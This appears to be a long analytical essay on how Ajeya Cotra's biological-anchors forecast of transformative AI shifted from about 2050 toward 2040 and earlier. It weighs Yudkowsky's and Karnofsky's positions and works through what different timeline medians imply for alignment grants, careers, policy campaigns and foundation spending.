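| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 3.8% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 1% |
| After 2050, or never | 40% | |

Readers thought the shape of Cotra's forecast was odd. One saw no reason for the dip between 2026 and 2030, and Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high. Another found the drop after 2040 surprisingly steep. She replied that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on computation from a low level and could not do so forever. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, inputs would grow more slowly, and the yearly chance of success would fall. She added that she wasn't sure exactly how this would work out. A reader agreed that growth in inputs would slow at some point, but said her numbers made sense only if she was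 fairly sure it would slow right around 2040.

### A lower bar

Cotra's top-ranked reason for shortening her forecast was that she had lowered the bar for TAI. On AXRP in 2021, she defined TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. While writing her report, she assumed this would take a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research and engineering would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce a model that could automate the rest of science.

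In her simplified example, researchers need ten more years of work to build an AI scientist. If they acquire AI developers that make their field ten times faster, they need about one year.

A commenter objected that this treats human labour as the main bottleneck, when computation limits even many small experiments. If half of the ten years consisted of waiting for experiments that AI developers couldn't speed up, the researchers would still need five and a half years. If Cotra is right, automated AI research and automated science arrive close together, and both are nearer than she had thought. If the commenter is right, part of the ten-year shift to her 2040 median comes from forecasting an easier event.

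### Shorter examples and cheaper computation

The lower bar also changed how Cotra weighted her anchors. In 2020 she had expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which would require long training examples. She had seen little evidence since then that training models to learn this way was taking less computation. Some people cited EfficientZero, a program that learned the workings of simple video games from about two hours of play each, as evidence of progress. She answered that a person watching such a game would understand it in 15 to 60 seconds, so the program was still far less efficient than people.

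Cotra no longer thought the first transformative models would need this ability. A model that writes code for AI research could learn from short examples, because an enormous amount of code exists and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program. A biology paper, by contrast, leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it.

Cotra therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its effective horizon is about one second, while her short-horizon anchor had averaged about 32 seconds. Dividing the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP by 32 gives about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Under the price, spending and efficiency assumptions of the earlier worked example, a company could afford this in about 2031.

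Cotra also decided that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were better value than the one she had used in her estimate, large buyers paid less than the rental price, and companies were getting more computation out of each chip. Together these changes cut her estimate of the price of computation nearly tenfold, which moves the example above from 2031 to about the end of 2028. Some later price estimates support this correction and others don't.

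Her other change to the growth inputs was less definite. She had extended past trends in hardware and algorithms, which she said she "didn't put very much thought into", and now wanted a model in which progress depends on how much people invest in research. Investment would probably rise if AI became profitable, and AI systems might do part of the research themselves. She credited Shulman with raising the point and Davidson with working it out. Alexander wrote in 2023 that Davidson's model helped persuade her to move her forecast to 2040.

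Cotra did not say that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. A reader commenting on her post asked whether she still expected the required computation to halve every two and a half years, since newer data suggested that it halved every year. Her assumed halving time later turned out to be her largest measured error.

### Progress that surprised her

Cotra's model assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would produce TAI at some large but not astronomical scale. Deep learning kept improving between 2020 and 2022, when it could have stalled, and this made her modestly more confident in that assumption.

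Some systems also improved faster than forecasters had predicted. Cotra was unsure how much this should change her dates, and thought she might be underreacting. A commenter pointed out that most of the surprise came from two of the four benchmarks in the forecasts, one testing mathematics and the other general knowledge. Researchers had set the records on both by combining fairly simple, known techniques with a great deal of computation. This fits Cotra's view that computation drives progress, but it is weaker evidence for her new claim that automating the researchers would speed up progress.

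### Reasons for later dates

Two of her reasons pointed the other way, though she considered them much weaker overall. One was that companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into products, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding tools that people liked better than OpenAI's Codex. She wrote this in August 2022, and it was soon out of date because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

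The other came from DeepMind's experiments with its Chinchilla language model. Cotra had assumed that training data should grow with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, but the experiments suggested that it should grow in direct proportion. One commenter put the best ratio for such models at about 30 tokens per parameter. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would then need about 14 times as many examples as her old rule implies. This delays the date in the worked example by about three years, which roughly cancels the correction to the price of computation.

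Another commenter found it strange that a more efficient way of training models should make AI arrive later, since developers could still use the old method. A third explained that the delay follows only if AGI must have a fixed number of parameters, as it does in a forecasting model that bases network size on the brain. But a brain may be larger than it needs to be, because an animal can't easily get more data without living longer. A smaller network trained on more data might do as well.

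Like Yudkowsky's objection, this one concerns whether a fact about brains still applies when engineers use computation differently. One reply was that a larger network would learn faster from new data, which might matter more for AGI than how efficiently developers can train it to a given level.

### The dialogue of 2023 and the interview of 2026

In a dialogue published on LessWrong in November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil gave their median estimates of how many years it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Cotra's answer implies 2036. A system that automated only AI research would fall well short of the 99% standard, so the lower bar Cotra used in 2022 can't explain why this date is earlier than 2040.

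By 2026 she expected such abilities sooner. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, a summary of her interview that year with 80,000 Hours, puts "top-human-expert-dominating AI" in the early 2030s. The term means systems better than the best people at any remote computer task. She expected AI research to be automated around the same time and progress to be fast afterwards.

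Cotra came third among more than 400 people in a survey that asked for predictions about AI in 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Her result meets Yudkowsky's demand that people who make long-range AI forecasts also predict the near future, though she relied on her own judgement and not on the 2020 model.

### Karnofsky

Karnofsky's revisions are harder to trace. In 2016 he claimed that TAI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and Cotra reported a probability for 2036 to check this claim. In November 2021 he still said "at least 10%" for 2036. Both figures are lower limits, so they don't show whether his estimate had changed.

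Karnofsky's median forecast of about 2060 dates from December 2021, when he had just read Yudkowsky's dialogue. It predates ChatGPT and his move to Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to what he expects now. In 2025 a commenter described Anthropic's public expectation as a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, but Karnofsky may not share his company's forecast.

Late in 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked for evidence about Open Philanthropy's past views in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One reply is evidently by Karnofsky, since it describes his November 2021 essay as an account of "my state of mind". In it he writes that he would now lower the top of that range, perhaps to around 50%. This change moves him further from Yudkowsky, who expects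 catastrophe.

### Whether the critique changed their minds

The dialogue did not change Karnofsky's median, which stayed at about 2060 in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He left aside what some readers had called the "meta-level core thing" in Yudkowsky's argument, saying he might write about it later.

Cotra described her 2022 post as a list of gradual changes and said a couple of people had asked for her current views. She thanked Shulman, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Davidson for particular arguments. All four accepted much of her approach, and Shulman and Christiano had publicly criticised Yudkowsky's dialogue. Neither Yudkowsky's 2025 post nor Alexander's 2026 article mentions Cotra replying directly to the dialogue.

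Cotra's reasons have little in common with Yudkowsky's. He had argued that a new kind of method would make her calculation irrelevant, while she became more confident that the existing methods would work. She expected coding models to automate a little of a researcher's work, then more, perhaps quite quickly. She still did not expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would cause a sudden jump in ability.

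Davidson seems to have been working on his model already. Someone who helped build it commented on Yudkowsky's 2025 post that the basic version existed by December 2021, the month of the dialogue. Davidson spent the next year adding features and responding to feedback.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2025 that his critique was clearly correct in retrospect and that, as he had predicted, it had "roughly zero impact or effect on OpenPhil". Others replied that many of Open Philanthropy's staff already had median forecasts of less than thirty years.

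The critique could still have contributed indirectly. Cotra wrote that for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late, and very rarely that they were too early. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow progress. She also saw pressure in the other direction, since a large revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable. Yudkowsky's dialogue was one of the most prominent complaints that her dates were too late, so it may have added to the pressure to shorten her forecast without supplying any of her reasons. Her own account isn't enough to tell, because people often don't know what changed their minds.

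### Two readings of the change

Yudkowsky sees the revisions as confirmation that Cotra's method was never sound. Another reading is that the method worked but needed better inputs. Alexander supports this reading in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, noting that using measured growth rates brings the date to about 2030. Years earlier, Kokotajlo had changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate and also got a median of around 2030.

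Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that "the intuition comes first" and that they then look for parameters to match, if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure what had caused what. He accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and said he now embraced this, because a model helped him state and refine his views. Yudkowsky replied that any argument for an early date built on that foundation would be invalid too.

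Yudkowsky is consistent here, since he objects to the method even when it gives dates closer to his own. In the same discussion he also complained that people trade timelines "as if they were astrological signs". But he has given dates too. One commenter recalled that in 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. In December 2022 he suggested that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which the commenter took to imply a median in late 2028. The commenter translated Cotra's 2020 forecast into a date of about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy, and did not find it obvious that her forecast had aged worse than Yudkowsky's dates. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things, and that he had called her dates too late only because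 people insisted that he name a direction.

Earlier dates alone can't show which reading is right. Cotra would have moved her date earlier if her method was sound and better evidence showed that her growth rates were too slow, but also if the method was worthless and AI was simply improving quickly. AI researchers who answered surveys without any calculation about brains also moved their 50% date twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The revised dates may also be wrong. Another commenter thought that Cotra would deserve credit for resisting very early forecasts if those turned out to be much too early.

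A commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that Cotra's 2022 post lists about five changes that shorten her timeline, and that none of them is simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Several of the most important ones lowered the estimated compute requirement by changing what the first transformative model has to do and how it would learn. Yudkowsky had said nobody knew this requirement. Cotra could reach 2040 by reconsidering it without changing her worst input, which suggests that her judgement about the requirement accounted for much of the change in her forecast. That supports his claim that the anchors left the answer open, though it doesn't show that they contained no information.

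If AGI arrives in about 2030, that alone will not show that the biological anchors were a good way to forecast it. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold each year, so compute requirements of 10^29 and 10^34 FLOP would give dates only about five years apart. People who extend the trend in METR's time horizons get similar dates without using biology. To test whether the anchors improve forecasts, someone would have to fix the weight given to each anchor now, update only the measured growth rates, and check whether the resulting forecast is more accurate than one that doesn't use biology.

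How developers build AGI would be stronger evidence. It would support Cotra's method if they used large trained networks and a 2020 design could have matched the result with some finite amount of extra computation. If the decisive step was something that 2020 designs could not have matched at any scale, Yudkowsky would have been right about the method, even if the corrected model had predicted the right year. Researchers could begin to test this with experiments like those that compared LSTMs and Transformers, training 2020 designs at increasing sizes to see whether they keep closing the gap with the newest designs or level off.

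## What a forecast of dates can do for alignment strategy

Moving a median AGI forecast from 2050 to 2040 matters to alignment research only if it changes what somebody does. Research funders, people choosing a career, campaigners for new laws and foundations with money to invest all make choices that could depend on when AGI arrives, some choices much more than others.

### Decisions that depend on the date

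Suppose that in 2026 two people each think the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant, but one has a median arrival date of 2030 and the other 2050. Real forecasts are less regular, but these are enough to compare decisions. The table gives the chance, under each forecast, that a project started in 2026 will be finished before AGI arrives.

| Time the project takes | With a median of 2030 | With a median of 2050 |
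|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 94% |
| 5 years | 42% | 87% |
| 10 years | 18% | 75% |
| 20 years | 3% | 56% |

A forecast can change which research projects a funder should choose. If the median date is 2030, a twenty-year project has to be worth more than 13 times as much as a five-year project of the same cost to be the better bet, but if the median is 2050, it has to be worth only about one and a half times as much. This matters only when the funder can't pay for both. Scott Alexander doubted that many thirty-year projects were competing for Open Philanthropy's money, and in 2021 Alexander Berger, then Karnofsky's co-chief executive, said the team responsible for long-term risks was well under budget because it didn't know where to put the money. In that situation, a better forecast would have changed few grants.

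The choice between training people and recruiting those already available also depends on the date. A graduate who takes a six-year doctorate before starting alignment work loses six years in which her work could have mattered. Assuming a career of at most forty years, including the doctorate, the degree has to make her about 2.8 times as productive to be worthwhile with a median forecast of 2030, and about 1.3 times as productive with a median of 2050. Many doctorates would provide the smaller gain but few would provide the larger one, so an early date favours recruiting experienced engineers and scientists from other fields.

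The date has less effect on when to press for policy. If a law takes five years from proposal to enforcement, starting the campaign now instead of five years from now raises the chance that the law is in force before AGI from 18% to 42% with the early median, and from 75% to 87% with the late one. Both forecasters have a reason to start now. The early one should probably ask for rules that existing agencies could apply to existing systems, while the late one has time to argue for a new regulator and can expect to revise its rules.

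A campaign that names a year also risks its credibility. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that calling the scenario *AI 2027* gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, at the expense of more cooperative people. One of the scenario's authors answered that the team would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication, and another pointed out that the scenario was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. A third person expected nobody to mind the title if AI was plainly no longer a normal technology by the end of 2027.

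How much a foundation should spend now depends heavily on when it expects AGI. If it holds money back for a year, the risk that AGI arrives before the money is spent is 16% with a median forecast of 2030 and 3% with a median of 2050. If the money would be useless after AGI, the foundation should wait only if it expects the money to do 19% more good next year with the 2030 median, or 3% more with the 2050 median. An investment return of 7% a year would therefore justify waiting only with the 2050 median.

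The calculation changes if the foundation invests in AI companies, whose shares might rise fastest in the years just before AGI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually large returns by betting that AI would progress faster than the markets expected. But to use such gains for alignment, the foundation would need enough warning to sell the shares and spend the money in time.

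### Planning with two years' warning

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters can't provide these medians reliably. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he advises people without special knowledge of where research is heading to adopt a general policy that needs no more than two years of warning. He says they may get even less if they don't watch closely for warning signs and take them seriously. He points out that two years before the first aeroplane flight and the first nuclear weapon, people were still saying that such things were fifty years away, while others had announced them decades too early. An outsider therefore can't tell from such claims how much time is left.

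Yudkowsky had explained why people may also fail to act on a warning in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing about it. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

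Yudkowsky concludes that people look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency. People know that most fire alarms are false, so in his view an alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave the building without embarrassment. He expected that no event would do this for AGI, that researchers would keep disagreeing about how close it was, and that anyone who waited for general agreement before starting work would start too late.

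The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came closer to an alarm than the essay would lead readers to expect. AI researchers moved their 50% date more than a decade earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. When Yudkowsky himself judges what people at Open Philanthropy believed, he counts only views they acted on or promoted before "the ChatGPT moment". But the release was at best a partial alarm, because the researchers who changed their forecasts still disagreed by decades.

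Yudkowsky's policy concerns how much warning people will have before AGI arrives, which could be two years even if AGI is thirty years away. Somebody who follows it can't wait for clear evidence before starting anything that takes more than two years to prepare, such as training researchers or passing a law. This advice is the same whether the median forecast is 2030 or 2050, and it is good advice for preparations that take few resources to make early and are hard to rush. It also fits a commenter's point to Karnofsky that, in decisions about what to do, the burden of proof should probably fall on people who want to do nothing.

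But the policy doesn't help a funder who can't afford to start every project at once. To choose between the five-year and the twenty-year project, the funder still has to judge how likely AI is to arrive early, and Yudkowsky offers only intuition about that.

### The people Karnofsky wanted to persuade

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends the forecast mainly as a way to persuade people who think transformative AI is nowhere close to take seriously the possibility that it is close. A grant-maker who allocates money by date would need more from the forecast than that.

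A median of 2030 serves that purpose as well as one of 2050. Alexander judges in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the headline date was about twenty years too late. An error of that size could ruin a twenty-year research plan, but it makes no difference to someone deciding whether to pay attention at all. The forecast was therefore more reliable for the purpose Karnofsky gave it than for the choices in the table above.

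Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's report gives people who expect AI soon for other reasons no cause to change their minds, but he thinks it helps rebut several biology-based arguments for early dates. In the discussion of his reply, he said the report had moved his own forecast later by showing him that some of these arguments were weaker than he had thought. He guessed that it had moved other people's forecasts earlier.

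He often acted as though 10 to 15 years remained rather than planning around his median, partly for the sake of leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if AGI arrives on a given schedule. The value of preparing for a schedule is the schedule's probability multiplied by that impact.

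Karnofsky's own figures show how much leverage his assumption requires. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and a two-in-three chance by 2100, which leaves up to 57% for the years between. Preparing only for arrival by 2036 is therefore a good choice if the effort would matter more than five and a half times as much then as it would if AI arrived later. That was plausible in 2021, when few people worked on alignment. If AGI were fifty years away, many others would have time to join the field and do much of the same work. But Karnofsky did not publish an estimate of the ratio, and Forethought's note disputes that early arrival obviously offers more leverage.

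Acting on an early date is easier to justify if the work is still useful when AGI arrives late. One contributor to *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to long ones and do little harm there, but thinks the reverse transfer is weaker. Methods for testing present models could be useful in 2030 and partly useful in 2050, while a twenty-year theoretical programme would be of little use if AGI arrived in the programme's fourth year. The contributor worries most about people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a catastrophe, since they may have more leverage if there is more time.

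### The authority of a long report

Yudkowsky worried that the report's length and care would make people trust Cotra's number more than they should. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had never pushed people to treat the draft as a fancy report. Cotra had announced it on LessWrong as a draft for comment, and more than a year later it was still a set of Google documents.

In 2025 Yudkowsky said he would probably not have objected if the funder had labelled the estimate as obviously wrong but possibly something to build on. One commenter who defended Bio Anchors agreed that it was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense", but called it the worst way of predicting timelines except for all the others. Another participant then asked whether it was a mistake to change one's mind a lot because of such an argument, even if no better one was available.

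The defender thought it would usually be a mistake to adopt Cotra's distribution directly, stop looking for other arguments, or do things that would be very harmful if her argument were wrong. But a person with only vague opinions could reasonably learn a lot from a weak argument, and a funder who waits for a strong one is also making a choice. The questioner objected that people can invent a crazy argument for any date, so the existence of one for 2050 is little evidence for that date.

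The objection holds against an argument that could have been built to reach any year, but the defender didn't think Bio Anchors was that arbitrary. Measured prices and budgets fixed part of the calculation and so limited the result, though Cotra had considerable freedom in weighting the anchors. A funder in 2020 therefore had reason to move some way towards her distribution, and to trust its conclusion that TAI was plausible within decades more than its exact median.

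### Effects on grants and on other people's forecasts

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander expected Cotra's report to affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky later made the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had held mistaken beliefs about both when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, that these beliefs controlled funding, and that the movement had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on a worldview like that of Cotra's report and of another in which Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

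In Yudkowsky's analogy, he is on a sinking steamship, shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, when a man in a much more expensive suit announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. A commenter answered that the analogy fails because the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink sooner.

Another commenter said that many staff concentrated on scenarios with earlier AGI and a higher risk of misalignment because they thought these were easier to influence. The commenter's sense was that most AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios in which AGI arrives in less than thirty years and the risk of misalignment is above 10%. If this is right, grant-makers were doing what Karnofsky said he did, and were not basing their spending on Cotra's median.

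Yudkowsky had said in advance that evidence that staff were free to disagree would not impress him, only evidence that the dissenters controlled money or publicity. An account of where most of the money went is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from memory, as does his account of what staff told him. The accounts could both be true, since staff may have cited the reports when they discussed MIRI while aiming most of their grants at earlier dates. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that it had no single institutional view.

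Open Philanthropy took AI seriously before Cotra's draft report. Karnofsky (2016) included the potential risks of advanced AI in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, four years before the draft. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which one commenter brought up, was made in 2017. Cotra's work could still have affected the size and choice of later grants.

There is better evidence that people near the funder privately expected AGI earlier than the report suggested. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight researchers independently drew probability distributions for when AGI would arrive. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034. Another commenter remembered that close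 advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected AGI in 10 to 20 years at the time.

Some of these people deliberately kept their views from the public. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 by two or so people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked for confidentiality, because they feared that saying so publicly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. This supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint, since outsiders who knew only the published median would have thought these advisers were less worried about the near future than they were.

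The funder's review process also delayed the release of a forecast with an earlier date. Davidson's model, with its median of 2043, came out two months after ChatGPT, but a person who had worked on its engineering said the report was basically finished well before ChatGPT's release. Another commenter said reports of this kind usually took more than a year, including a long final stage of expert review, and rejected the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held this one back until the public mood changed. The delay kept a better model from the public for some months, but 2050 was not the only date available, because Cotra had by then published her own move to 2040.

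The effect of Cotra's report on other forecasters was largely the opposite of the complacency Yudkowsky feared. Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, and said that when people asked for his views he first checked whether they had read it. If they had, he explained why he thought AI would need much less computation than she estimated. If they hadn't, he told them why all discussion of timelines should start from her framework. He used her model to argue for earlier dates, and later helped write *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky considers such arguments worthless whichever date they favour, but arguments for earlier dates hardly encourage complacency.

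### How far the two sides differed in practice

Karnofsky often planned for a date ten to fifteen years away, which in December 2021 meant 2031 to 2036. That falls within the range of 2025 to 2040 that he inferred from Yudkowsky's dialogue. Karnofsky reached his dates by giving extra weight to the cases in which he could do the most, while Yudkowsky relied on an intuition he would not turn into a number. Both methods imply starting immediately on preparations that take a long time.

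They differed more over what to tell the public. Karnofsky thought a published median helped persuade people who were ignoring AI, while Yudkowsky thought it reassured people who should have been alarmed. Each could be right about different readers, but nobody seems to have surveyed them to find out which effect was larger.

In practice, the two sides disagreed most about how dangerous AGI is and what to do about it. Yudkowsky argued that a funder who thinks AGI is many years away and probably won't kill everyone ends up paying for papers that do more harm than good. A commenter who knew Open Philanthropy's staff said this described their attitudes poorly. Yudkowsky also thinks catastrophe is much more likely than Karnofsky does. Even if they had agreed in 2021 that AGI would arrive in 2035, they would still have disagreed about which research could make it safe.
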